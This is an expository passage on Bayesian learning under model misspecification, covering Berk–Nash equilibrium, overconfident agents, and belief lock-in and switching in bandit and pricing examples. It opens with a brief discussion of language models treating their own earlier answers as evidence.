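Language models may be prone to this error because their input mixes their own earlier words with other people's. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model may treat the name as a fact in everything it writes next.

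There is little direct evidence that this happens in current language-model agents. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing it. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, with or without advice, and with the first answer either visible or hidden. When they hid the first answer and gave no advice, the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 12B was almost exactly what Bayes' rule required, but when they showed it, the model was overconfident by 21 percentage points. Across all the kinds of advice they tried, showing the first answer reduced the rate of changes of mind from 32.5% to 13.1%.

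In an easier task, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the answer it was shown 74.5% of the time after a replacement, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it wasn't just copying.

Gemma's first answer contained nothing it couldn't work out again from the question, so its extra confidence is the kind of mistake the theory predicts. But the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The model may have learned from human text that people who give an answer tend to know it, or its training may have rewarded consistency. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. This could be partly justified for o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. If it can no longer see its earlier reasoning, it is in the same position as the doctor with the old prescription. All these models are more than a year old.

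Models may also treat their own actions as evidence about the writer rather than the world. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models working through long tasks make more errors when they can see their own past errors. They may take these errors as a sign that the writer is unreliable and continue in the same style. Asking models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem, but showing them only the most recent steps helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on model size and goes away when models reason before answering.

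Other recent work studies related questions but doesn't test this one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that an agent in a simulated maze reported less uncertainty as it settled on a move. But the agent could see the whole maze and had no record of its earlier moves, so it could not mistake those moves for evidence about a hidden state. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small models to predict interacting agents and found that the models tracked each agent separately. In their theory, beliefs about two agents stay separate if those beliefs start out uncorrelated. Self-delusion arises in the opposite case, when the expert's knowledge and the world's responses have a common cause.

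Agents that use software tools can obtain evidence that doesn't depend on their own guesses. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues that running code or writing to a database counts as an intervention if the agent alone determines the value it sets, independently of that value's usual causes. Asking the same language model a rephrased question doesn't qualify, because both answers come from the same source, and a model that guessed "Maxwell" once may well guess it again.

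## Best-fitting beliefs when every available model is wrong

The imitator that treated its own guesses as evidence went wrong because none of its hypotheses allowed for the person acting being ignorant. Most models of the world leave something out, and if the true process is missing from the model class, the posterior cannot converge to it, however well the agent experiments.

### Berk's theorem for data the agent does not influence

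For independent draws from a fixed distribution $Q$, the posterior ends up on the models with the smallest KL divergence from $Q$, a set that Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, called the asymptotic carrier. Esponda and Pouzo give a version of the theorem with a rate. Take any closed set $C$ of models that contains none of the best-fitting ones, and let

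$$\rho_C=\min_{\theta\in C}KL(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)-\min_{\theta\in\Theta}KL(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)$$

be the gap between the best model in $C$ and the best model in the whole class $\Theta$. After $t$ observations, the posterior probability of $C$ is at most of the order of $e^{-t\rho_C}$.

The proof follows Schwartz's, with the best-fitting models in place of the truth. On average, the models in $C$ fall behind the best ones by at least $\rho_C$ nats of log-likelihood per observation. In the earlier example of a fair coin with candidate rates of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the best model, 0.6, has a divergence of 0.020 and the next best, 0.3, has 0.087. After 100 tosses the average lead is 6.7 nats, or odds of about 800 to 1 for 0.6 over 0.3, even though the true rate is 0.5.

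Esponda and Pouzo point out that maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the single model under which the data are most probable, tends toward the same models as Bayesian learning. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the Bayesian result to models with infinitely many unknowns.

Berk also showed that the posterior can keep shifting between models that fit equally well, as it does for the fair coin with candidate rates of 0.25 and 0.75. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 3, and each failure divides them by 3. Even so, after 100 tosses there is a 76% chance that the agent is more than 98% sure of one of the two rates, and after 10,000 tosses the chance is 98%. If successes are four ahead of failures, the odds are 81 to 1, and the agent assigns a 2% probability to their ever returning to even.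 Because the coin is fair, they are in fact certain to return to even infinitely often.

Doob's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it relies on the agent's own predictions, which are wrong under both models here. The mistake can also cost money. Suppose that on each toss the agent can either bet, winning a dollar if it is right, or take a sure 60 cents. It bets whenever the numbers of successes and failures so far differ. It expects to win between 62 and 75 cents from each bet, but wins only 50 cents on average.

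### Solving for belief and behaviour together

With data of this kind, we can find the best-fitting models first and then work out what the agent will do. This order doesn't work for self-chosen data. The agent with two coins is certain that they share one success rate, when the true rates are 0.8 for red and 0.4 for blue. If it tosses the red coin in a share $s$ of periods, it settles on a rate of $0.4+0.4s$. We therefore need to know $s$ to find its belief, but in general $s$ depends on that belief.

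Esponda and Pouzo therefore defined an equilibrium that determines both. Let $U(a,\theta)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ according to model $\theta$, and let $\bar K(\theta,\sigma)$ be the average divergence defined earlier, weighted by the shares $\sigma(a)$ of periods in which the agent takes each action. Behaviour $\sigma$ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief $\mu$ satisfies two conditions:

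$$\sigma(a)>0\ \Rightarrow\ a\in\arg\max_{a'}\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,U(a',\theta)$$

$$\mu(\theta)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\bar K(\theta',\sigma)$$

Every action the agent takes must be optimal given its belief, and every model it still believes possible must be among those that best fit the data its behaviour produces. In a game, the same two conditions apply to each player, and the true process a player faces depends on what the others do.

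Suppose a success pays $1 with the red coin and $1.10 with the blue one. An agent that is certain both coins have the same success rate prefers blue, whatever it thinks that rate is. It tosses only blue, so $s=0$, and its belief settles on 0.4. It earns 44 cents per period on average, as it expects to, and never learns that red would earn it 80 cents.

The second condition replaces the exact match that defines a self-confirming equilibrium. If the model class contains the true process, the smallest possible average divergence is zero, and only models that correctly predict the results of the agent's actions achieve it, so every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the best-fitting models also make the same predictions about the actions the agent doesn't take, those predictions must be correct too, and the agent's behaviour is optimal.

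The main argument for Berk–Nash equilibrium is a theorem by Esponda and Pouzo that behaviour can settle only at such an equilibrium, provided that small random changes in payoffs smooth out the agent's choices. The next section covers whether behaviour settles at all.

### A worker who overrates her ability

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied people who are certain that they are more able than they are, and who learn about something else that affects their results. In one of their examples, a worker with ability $\alpha$ chooses an effort $a$ and produces

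$$y=(\alpha+a)\,\theta+\text{noise}$$

where $\theta$ is the return to ability and effort, which she has to learn. Suppose effort costs her $a^2/2$, the noise has a variance of 1, and her true ability and the true return are both 1. She is certain that her ability is 2.

If she believes the return is $\theta$, one more unit of effort brings in $\theta$ and costs $a$, so she chooses $a=\theta$. If she keeps her effort at $a$, her average output is $1+a$, whereas her model predicts $(2+a)\theta$. With normal noise of known variance, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between the two averages,

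$$K(\theta,a)=\tfrac12\big((2+a)\,\theta-(1+a)\big)^2$$

which is zero at $\theta=(1+a)/(2+a)$. In equilibrium, effort equals the believed return, so

$$a=\frac{1+a}{2+a}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a^2+a-1=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx0.618$$

Her effort and her belief about the return are both 0.618. She predicts an output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which matches her actual average output of 1 + 0.618. After subtracting the cost of effort, she earns 1.43, but she would earn 1.50 with an effort of 1.

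To see how she gets there, suppose she starts out knowing the true return and changes her effort so rarely that her belief settles between changes. Heidhues and colleagues use a similar simplification to explain the dynamics.

| Effort | Output she expects | Actual average output | Return she then infers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 | 0.667 | 1.500 |
| 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 1.444 |
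| 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 | 1.430 |
| 0.619 | 1.621 | 1.619 | 0.618 | 1.427 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.427 |

She starts with the correct belief about the return and the best possible level of effort, but moves away from both as she learns. Her output is lower than she expects from the ability she believes she has, and she can only attribute the shortfall to a low return. Believing the return is 0.667, she cuts her effort by a third of a unit and expects to lose 0.222 in output. She loses 0.333 because the true return is 1. She takes the extra loss as further evidence that the return is low and cuts her effort again.

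If her effort had stayed fixed at 1, her belief would have stopped at 0.667. Heidhues and colleagues proved that an overconfident agent that starts at or above the best action ends up with a less accurate belief if it can adjust its action as it learns than if it can't. Their result applies when the best action depends on the unknown quantity but not on ability, or depends on the two in opposite ways.

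Nothing she sees at an effort of 0.618 gives her a reason to work harder. She predicts that an effort of 1 would produce 1.854 and leave her with 1.354 after costs, less than she earns now. The same pessimism can make her leave a job she should keep. Suppose another job pays 1.45. At first she expects 2.5 from her current job and stays. Once her belief settles, she expects 1.427 and quits, although a worker who knew her own ability would stay and earn 1.50. Heidhues and colleagues found that overconfidence can make people quit too early, though it is better known for making them persist too long.

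### Large losses and harmless errors

The worker loses only about 5% of what she could earn, because payoffs change little near the best effort. The loss can be much larger when a wrong action reduces the payoff more. Suppose a manager has ability 10 but is certain it is 11, and a subordinate has ability 20. The team produces the sum of their actual abilities, minus $k$ for each unit of difference between the responsibility the manager delegates and the subordinate's ability.

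With $k=0.5$, the manager eventually rates the subordinate at 18, and the team loses 1 unit of output. With $k=0.9$, the rating falls to 10. The team then produces 10 + 20 − 9 = 21, exactly the 11 + 10 that the manager expects, but it could have produced 30. An error of 1 about the manager's own ability has led to an error of 10 about the subordinate's. If company rules had fixed the subordinate's responsibility at 20, the manager would have rated them at 19.5. Heidhues and colleagues proved that, in problems of this type, increasing the loss from a wrong action moves the agent's belief further from the truth, because acting on the mistake does the agent more harm and it needs a more pessimistic belief to account for the results.

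Underrating oneself does less damage. A manager who is certain that their own ability is 9 sees the team produce more than expected and starts to overrate the subordinate. The manager then gives the subordinate too much responsibility, which lowers output and limits how far the rating rises. The rating stops at 20.5, and the team loses about half a unit of output.

Heidhues and colleagues connect the overconfident case to what management researchers call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which a disappointed manager tightens control, the subordinate loses motivation, and the manager takes the worse results as confirmation. The resemblance is suggestive, but such accounts don't show that overconfidence starts the process or that managers update their beliefs this way.

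An overconfident agent can also learn to act optimally. Suppose the manager decides only how hard to work, and the best effort depends on the team's total ability. A manager who overestimates their own ability at 11 and underestimates the subordinate's at 19 still has the right total of 30, and so chooses the right effort. Data that cannot separate the two abilities are helpful here, because the error about the subordinate can completely cancel the manager's overconfidence. Statisticians usually regard such data as an obstacle to learning.

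The quality of the decision depends on whether the best-fitting model correctly predicts the effects of changing the action. Esponda and Pouzo compare two people who don't realise that their tax rate rises with income. Suppose income equals effort plus normal noise, effort $x$ costs $x^2/2$, and the tax on an income of $z$ is $z^2/4$. The first person believes that tax is a fixed proportion of income and learns the average rate, $x/4$. The second believes that tax is a constant plus a fixed rate on each additional dollar, and learns the correct rate on the last dollar, $x/2$. The first person chooses 0.80 units of effort. The second chooses 0.67, which is the best choice. Both have the wrong theory of the tax system, but the second person's theory is accurate about small changes around the income they earn.

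A government may believe that inflation reduces unemployment when only unexpected inflation does. As long as the public's inflation forecast stays the same, the two theories make identical predictions, because the forecast becomes part of the constant in the government's equation. The government therefore chooses the same policy as one that understands the role of surprise and takes the forecast as given. Esponda and Pouzo conclude that the government's model isn't misspecified in equilibrium, although it appears to be.

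### Best models that still fit badly

The worker and the manager correctly predict their average results, but in other equilibria the best available model keeps making errors that are visible in the agent's own records.

Esponda and Pouzo work out a case based on a story by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about instructors who believe that criticism works and praise backfires. A student performs twice, and the two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The instructor's reaction to the first performance has no effect on the second, but the instructor believes that the second equals the first plus an effect of praise or criticism, plus noise. This model excludes regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad performance to be followed by a more ordinary one. Students improve on average after a bad performance, which usually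 earns criticism, so the instructor credits the criticism.

Suppose that dishonest feedback, meaning praise for a bad performance or criticism of a good one, lowers the instructor's payoff by twice the performance's distance from zero. An instructor who understood regression to the mean would criticise only the worse half of first performances. In the Berk–Nash equilibrium, the instructor criticises 81% of all first performances, believing that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43. These values fit best, but they still fit poorly. After criticising a first performance of −2, the instructor expects −1.67 next time, when the true average is 0. The average divergence stays at about 0.26 nats per student, however many students the instructor teaches.

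A buyer who ignores adverse selection can be in either position, depending on what he sees. Suppose sellers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and every good is worth $30 more to the buyer than to its seller. The buyer posts a price $a$, and a seller accepts if the price is at least the seller's own valuation. The goods he gets are worth $30+a/2$ to him on average, so a higher price attracts better goods. The buyer knows how many sellers accept at each price but believes that a good's value to him is unrelated to the price its seller will accept. If he thinks goods are worth $v$ on average, he maximises $(a/100)(v-a)$ by offering $v/2$.

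First suppose he sees only the values of the goods he buys. If he starts at $30, the best price, his purchases are worth $45 on average, so he lowers his offer to $22.50. That attracts worse goods, worth $41.25 on average, so he lowers it again. He eventually settles on $20, where his purchases are worth $40 on average, and earns $20 on one offer in five, or $4 per period. His prediction for this price is right, but he is wrong about prices he doesn't offer. He thinks goods would still be worth $40 on average if he offered $30, where he would actually earn $4.50 per period.

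If he also sees every seller's asking price, his price stays at $20, but his model no longer fits his data. Among the goods he buys, those with an asking price near $0 are worth about $30 and those with an asking price near $20 are worth about $50. This pattern is evidence of adverse selection, but no hypothesis in his model class can account for it.

If the buyer sees the value of every good, sold or not, he correctly learns that goods are worth $80 on average and offers $40. He expects two in five offers to be accepted and to gain $40 on each, or $16 per period on average. But the goods he actually gets are worth only $50 on average, so he earns $4 per period. In this example, better information has moved his offer from too low to too high, and he is no better off. He keeps earning a quarter of what he expects and never revises the assumption that causes the shortfall.

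### Why more data does not help

More data make the agent more confident in the best-fitting model. After 10,000 periods at her equilibrium effort, the worker's posterior standard deviation for the return is about 0.004, and her estimate is 100 standard deviations from the true return.

An agent could check its model by subtracting predicted output from actual output and comparing the difference with the noise it expects. Heidhues and colleagues proved that an overconfident agent whose belief has settled passes this test even with infinitely many observations. In the long run it predicts average output correctly, so it also recovers the noise correctly.

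More varied data don't correct the worker's belief either, if she only applies Bayes' rule. Suppose her employer makes her alternate between an effort of 0 and an effort of 1. The best-fitting return is then 8/13, or 0.615, almost the same as before. She now predicts an output of 1.23 at effort 0, where she produces 1 on average, and 1.85 at effort 1, where she produces 2. Her predictions no longer match her average output, but updating only changes her estimate of the return. Her model fixes her ability at 2, so no amount of data can change that belief.

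Patience helped the agent with two options keep trying the better one, but it doesn't help the worker. She believes that every effort level gives her an unbiased estimate of the return, and that only the precision varies. Once she is nearly certain of the return, she sees nothing to gain from experimenting. Heidhues and colleagues proved that an agent that values the future reaches the same belief as a myopic one in problems like hers, where output is linear in the unknown quantity and effort is bounded.

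Patience is harder to analyse when actions have lasting effects, such as savings that determine next year's income. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extended the equilibrium to these problems. In one example, a job seeker doesn't realise that workers are more likely to lose their jobs when new ones are scarce. She searches mostly at bad times, becomes too pessimistic about finding work, and accepts wages that are too low. They found that when actions have lasting effects, an agent may expect experimentation to leave it worse off, which can't happen when the same decision repeats. For patient agents, they therefore consider only steady states in which the agent believes it has nothing left to learn.

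### Choosing the model class and finding the equilibrium

An economist must specify which models the agent considers before the equilibrium can determine the agent's beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo argue that this is still better than assuming the beliefs directly. An economist who observed the instructor could assume a belief that criticism works, but might then wrongly expect the same belief in a setting where the instructor criticises people at random. Assuming instead that the instructor overlooks regression to the mean gives the right belief in each setting. However, the explanation depends on assuming the right mistake, and the theory also assumes that the agent never questions that mistake.

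A model's divergence from the truth is also a poor guide to how much the agent loses by using it. The overconfident manager's model has an average divergence of zero, yet the manager loses almost a third of the team's possible output. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) derives an upper limit on the loss in problems where actions have lasting effects. It also gives conditions under which the agent's steady-state behaviour and beliefs rise when, for example, effort becomes more worthwhile.

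There may be many equilibria, as with the red and blue coins when both pay the same. When models tie for best fit, there may also be no single belief that supports all the agent's actions. The agent betting on a fair coin bets on success when it is nearly sure the chance of success is 0.75, and on failure when it is nearly sure the chance is 0.25, but no single belief makes both bets better than the sure 60 cents. Esponda and Pouzo allow for such cases with a generalised equilibrium, in which each action may be supported by its own belief from the best-fit set.

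Esponda and Pouzo proved that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, though it may require the agent to divide its time between actions. The proof assumes that if a model in the agent's class rules out an outcome that can happen, the class also contains models arbitrarily close to it that rule out no possible outcome. Without this condition there may be no equilibrium. Suppose action A succeeds a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time. The agent has two models. The first says that A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time, while the second gives both a success rate of one quarter. The payoffs make A the better choice under the first model and B the better choice under the second. If the agent keeps taking A, a success eventually rules out the first model, and the agent switches to B. But if it takes only B, the first model fits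 perfectly, and A is the better choice under that model.

The agent's eventual behavior then depends on its past. If it has ever succeeded with A, it has permanently ruled out the first model. It takes B in every later period and remains certain of the second model, although the first would fit everything it sees from then on.

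## Whether beliefs settle, lock in or keep switching

An agent with a wrong model may never reach an equilibrium. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that such an agent can switch between two actions forever.

### A monopolist who cannot settle on a price

In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a monopolist can charge $2 or $10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in $68 per period and the high price $20. The monopolist believes that sales at price $p$ are $\alpha-\beta p$ plus normal noise, with an intercept $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and a slope $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The true intercept is 42 and the true slope is 4, so the true line is outside the model class.

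| Price charged in every period | Best-fitting demand lines | Revenue they predict at $2 | Revenue they predict at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | intercept 40, slope 3 | $68 | $100 |
| $10 | slope 3.1 to 3.5, intercept 33 to 37 | $54 to $60 | $20 |

If the monopolist keeps charging either $2 or $10, the data eventually make the other price look better. At $2 it sells 34 units, and the only demand line in its class that exactly fits this result predicts sales of 10 units at $10, so $10 looks better. But when it charges $10 it sells only 2 units, and $2 is the better price under every line that fits those sales.

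An equilibrium therefore has to involve both prices. Let $s$ be the share of periods in which the monopolist charges $10. When this share is small, the best-fitting line has the highest intercept allowed, 40, and the slope that minimises

$$(1-s)(2\beta-6)^2+s\,(10\beta-38)^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\beta=\frac{3+92s}{1+24s}$$

The terms in brackets are the errors in predicted sales at the two prices. The monopolist is willing to charge both prices only if it expects the same revenue from each, so $2(40-2\beta)=10(40-10\beta)$, which gives a slope of 10/3. The formula for $\beta$ gives this value when $s=1/36$. If the share is any higher, the low price looks strictly better, so this is the only equilibrium.

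With this belief, the monopolist expects $66.67 per period from either price. It actually earns $68 in 35 periods out of 36 and $20 in the other, which also averages $66.67. The averages match because the best-fitting slope is the one at which the sales errors, weighted by price, cancel out. Total revenue therefore gives no sign of a problem. Tracking sales at the high price separately would show the error, since the monopolist expects to sell 6.7 units there and sells 2.

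Esponda and Pouzo show that the share of high prices converges to 1/36 with probability one. The monopolist's belief also converges, to an intercept of 40 and a slope of 10/3, but the price never does. At that belief the monopolist is indifferent between the two prices, so ever smaller changes in its estimate can switch its choice. Nyarko found that the price would have converged to the best one if the monopolist's model class had included the true line.

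### Drift with two wrong models

The monopolist's belief can settle because its model class contains a line that makes both prices equally attractive. An agent that considers only two models may have no model that makes its actions equally attractive. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what happens to such an agent when it uses Thompson sampling to choose between two actions, or "arms".

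Suppose that model X predicts an average payoff of $x$ from an arm and model Y predicts $y$, while the true average is $m$. Payoffs have normal noise with a variance of 1, as both models assume. A payoff of $r$ then changes the log-odds of X against Y by

$$\tfrac12(r-y)^2-\tfrac12(r-x)^2=(x-y)\Big(r-\frac{x+y}{2}\Big)$$

Averaging over the payoffs gives the drift for that arm:

$$\Delta=(x-y)\Big(m-\frac{x+y}{2}\Big)$$

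The drift equals the difference between the two predictions times the gap between the true average and their midpoint. It is towards the model whose prediction is closer to the true average.

Suppose X predicts averages of 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, and Y predicts the reverse. An agent picks arm 1 if it believes X and arm 2 if it believes Y. The midpoint of the two predictions is 0.5 for both arms.

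| True averages (arm 1, arm 2) | Drift on arm 1 | Drift on arm 2 | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.3 | locks in on one arm | 0.2 if it is arm 1, otherwise 0 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | switches forever, arm 1 in 75% of periods | 0.05 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | settles on arm 1 | 0 |

Positive numbers favour X. In this example, the agent locks in if both arms pay more than 0.5, because either arm then does well enough to support the model that recommends it. If both pay less, the agent keeps switching, because whichever arm it tries does worse than it expected and it goes back to the other.

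### Lock-in on the better or the worse arm

If the true averages are 0.6 and 0.8, the log-odds of an agent that gives X a probability of $\pi$ change on average by $0.1\pi-0.3(1-\pi)$. This is positive only if $\pi$ is above 75%, so the agent tends to become surer of X above that threshold and surer of Y below it. But a single payoff typically moves the log-odds by about 1, far more than the average change, so early luck largely decides the outcome.

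Dai and colleagues proved that the posterior settles on one of the two models, with probabilities that depend on the agent's starting belief. An agent that starts from even odds has about a 23% chance of settling on X, if the log-odds are treated as moving continuously. An agent that settles on X takes arm 1 forever and loses 0.2 per period. The paper's appendix gives the chance of settling on X as $-\Delta_2/(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)$, which would be 75% here. But that expression is the threshold belief, and a higher threshold makes that outcome less likely.

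Occasional experiments don't correct this error, although they can when one of the models is true. An agent that has locked in on arm 1 gains 0.1 nats of evidence for X each time it plays that arm and loses 0.3 each time it tries arm 2. Forced trials of arm 2 can therefore permanently overturn the belief in X only if they take up more than a quarter of all periods.

### Endless switching

With true averages of 0.4 and 0.2, the signs are reversed. Confidence in X leads the agent to arm 1, where the results count against X, and confidence in Y leads it to arm 2, where they count against Y. Dai and colleagues proved that the posterior never settles, but the probability of finding it in any given range does. Once that has happened, the log-odds can't rise or fall on average, so the share $s$ of periods on arm 1 must satisfy

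$$-0.1\,s+0.3\,(1-s)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=0.75$$

The agent takes the worse arm in a quarter of periods and loses 0.05 per period on average, however much data it has. By the same continuous approximation, it is more than 90% sure of one model or the other about 60% of the time.

Dai and colleagues describe this outcome as outside the Berk–Nash framework because belief and behaviour never settle. The framework still correctly predicts how often the agent takes arm 1. When that share is 75%, the two models fit equally well, and an agent who gave them even odds would expect the same payoff from both arms, so this share is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. However, the equilibrium fixes the belief at one half, while the agent's actual belief keeps changing. A myopic agent would also take arm 1 in 75% of periods, since the calculation doesn't depend on how the agent turns beliefs into choices.

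### When one model fits better everywhere

In the last row of the table, X fits better on both arms, so the posterior converges to X whatever the agent does. Dai and colleagues call this uniform dominance. Their summary of the two-model case lists a long-run loss of zero, but the loss is zero only if the winning model recommends the better arm.

Suppose Y's prediction for arm 2 is 3 instead of 1, and the true averages are 0.6 for arm 1 and 1.2 for arm 2. X is closer on both arms. On arm 1, X predicts 1 and Y predicts 0; on arm 2, X is off by 1.2 and Y by 1.8. The agent therefore becomes certain of X and takes arm 1, which yields 0.6 less per period than arm 2, even though Y ranks the arms correctly.

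If the same arm is optimal under both models, the agent never takes the other one. Berk's theorem then applies, but the agent behaves the same whichever model the posterior settles on.

### The same error with a finer model class

Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a seller who is sure of the wrong slope for its demand curve and uncertain about the intercept. The seller can keep switching prices forever only if it underestimates how sensitive customers are to price, as Nyarko's monopolist does. If it overestimates their sensitivity, it can lock in on one price.

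For example, suppose true demand at price $p$ is $15-2p$, but the seller is certain that the slope is 1 and considers intercepts of only 12 and 8. The best price would be $6 if the intercept were 12 and $4 if it were 8. At $6 the seller sells 3 units on average, which is closer to the 2 predicted by the low intercept than to the 6 predicted by the high one. At $4 it sells 7 on average, which is closer to the high intercept's 8 than to the low one's 4. Sales at each price therefore favor the intercept that makes the other price optimal, so the seller keeps switching. It spends half its time at each price and earns $23 per period on average.

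The seller could settle if it allowed for every intercept in between. A myopic seller would arrive at an intercept of 10 and a price of $5, where it correctly expects to sell 5 units. It would earn $25 per period, compared with about $28 at the best price, $3.75. Allowing for the extra intercepts stops the switching and reduces the loss, but it also removes the fluctuating sales forecasts that might have made the seller suspicious.

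Larger classes of models also tend to lose most of their members. An agent can keep switching among all its models only if some mixture of the drifts they produce cancels out. Dai and colleagues calculate that, if the drifts were independent draws from a symmetric distribution, the chance would be $2^{1-M}$ for $M$ models, or 1 in 512 for ten. Real models are related, so the number is only illustrative. When no mixture cancels out, the posterior drops one or more models, and the same analysis applies to those left. The agent may end up with one model or keep switching among a few.

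### Which equilibria learning can reach

An agent's actions can converge only to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because the agent would stop taking an action that wasn't optimal under its best-fitting models. Nyarko's monopolist has no equilibrium with a single price, so its price cannot converge.

The converse fails, because an agent can start very close to an equilibrium and still leave it. In 2021, Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack proved that, in problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, an action is *uniformly stable* if and only if it is *uniformly strict*. An action is uniformly strict if it is the only optimal action under every belief confined to the action's best-fit set. It is uniformly stable if agents whose beliefs start close enough to that set end up taking it forever with probability as close to one as we like. The result holds for both patient and myopic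 agents.

In the earlier example, coin A succeeds half the time and coin B has a rate of 0.7 or 0.3. If B's true rate is 0.7, only the 0.7 model fits B's results, and B is the better coin under that model. Taking B is therefore uniformly stable, and an agent that starts out nearly certain of 0.7 will probably stay with B. Taking A is not uniformly stable, because both models fit A's results and B is the better coin under one of them. A pessimistic agent can still get stuck on A, so an equilibrium that fails the stability test can still trap agents that start with the wrong beliefs.

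Stability near an equilibrium doesn't show whether an agent that starts far away will ever reach it. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack answered this question for agents who believe that their actions have no effect on outcomes. Take an analyst who forecasts each day whether a share will rise, unaware that her followers trade on the forecast. The share rises 60% of the time after she predicts a rise and 40% of the time after she predicts a fall. She thinks the chance of a rise is either always 70% or always 30%. A run of rises makes her favour 70% and predict more rises, which her followers' trades help bring about. Each forecast is uniformly strict, and whatever odds she starts with, each has a positive chance of becoming permanent. She is right only 60% of the time, although she expects to be right 70% of the time.

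### A true belief that does not last

Small errors can also make a true belief unstable. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii (2023) studied a person who learns about her own ability and chooses how much effort to put into finding out. Suppose her success rate is 0.5 plus 0.2 for each unit of effort. She considers effects of 0.2 and 0.4, which include the true effect, but she mistakenly thinks the base rate is 0.49.

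At an effort of 0.05 she succeeds 51% of the time. The high-ability model predicts 51%, while the low-ability model predicts 50% because of the error in the base rate. The high-ability model also fits better at any lower effort. When she is nearly sure of her ability, she has little left to learn and puts in very little effort. The results then lead her away from the correct belief that her ability is low, but sustain the mistaken belief that it is high.

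Both beliefs are Berk–Nash equilibria, because someone who is certain makes no effort, and without effort both models fit equally well. However, only the false belief is stable. A smaller error in the base rate does not change this, because her effort eventually falls so low that any error outweighs what the effort reveals. Frick and colleagues showed that with more than two ability levels, such a person ends up believing she has the highest, whatever her true ability.

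### Following frequencies when actions don't settle

The monopolist's price never converges but the share of high prices does. Proving this takes a different method, which Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, developed for general problems with finitely many actions. They describe the share $s_t$ of periods in which the agent has taken an action up to period $t$. Its next value is

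$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,(z_{t+1}-s_t)$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is 1 if the agent takes that action in the next period and 0 if not. The action depends on the agent's belief, which makes the equation hard to use. They proved that after many periods the posterior puts nearly all its weight on models that come close to the best fit for the frequencies so far, whether or not those frequencies ever settle. The next action therefore depends, approximately, on past frequencies alone.

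Each period changes the share by less than the one before, so it helps to measure time by its logarithm, $\tau$. In the monopolist's case the share of high prices then follows

$$\frac{ds}{d\tau}=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } s<1/36\\ -s & \text{if } s>1/36\end{cases}$$

At exactly 1/36 the monopolist is indifferent, so any rate between these two is possible. Mathematicians call an equation that allows several rates at one point a *differential inclusion*. The share moves towards 1/36 from either side. If the monopolist has charged $10 in each of the first 100 periods, it charges $2 until about period 3,600, when the share reaches 1/36. After that it charges $10 about once for every 35 periods at $2.

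When every solution of the inclusion approaches the same point at a guaranteed speed from any start, the frequencies converge to that point with probability one. Esponda and colleagues say that theirs was the first result of this kind for examples like Nyarko's. The result gives a meaning to an equilibrium in which the agent divides its time between actions without ever deliberately randomising. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the method can't rule out that the frequencies converge to an unstable equilibrium.

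Action frequencies may also fail to converge. The earlier agent that bets on a fair coin, and thinks the success rate is either 0.75 or 0.25, bets on success whenever successes are ahead. After many tosses, there is a 41% chance that either successes or failures have led for more than 90% of the time. This chance doesn't shrink as the tosses continue, so the long-run shares of the agent's bets never settle.

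### When patience keeps an agent from settling

In 2017, Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Strack studied an agent that has two models and learns in continuous time. They showed that a patient agent may experiment forever where a myopic one would settle down.

Adding a third option, a sure payoff of 0.6, to the example with endless switching shows how this happens. The other two arms pay 0.4 and 0.2 on average, so the sure payoff is the best choice. A myopic agent takes it whenever its probability for X is between 40% and 60%, since it then expects less than 0.6 from either arm. The switching eventually brings its belief into that range. The sure payoff carries no information, so the belief then stops changing and the agent keeps taking the sure payoff.

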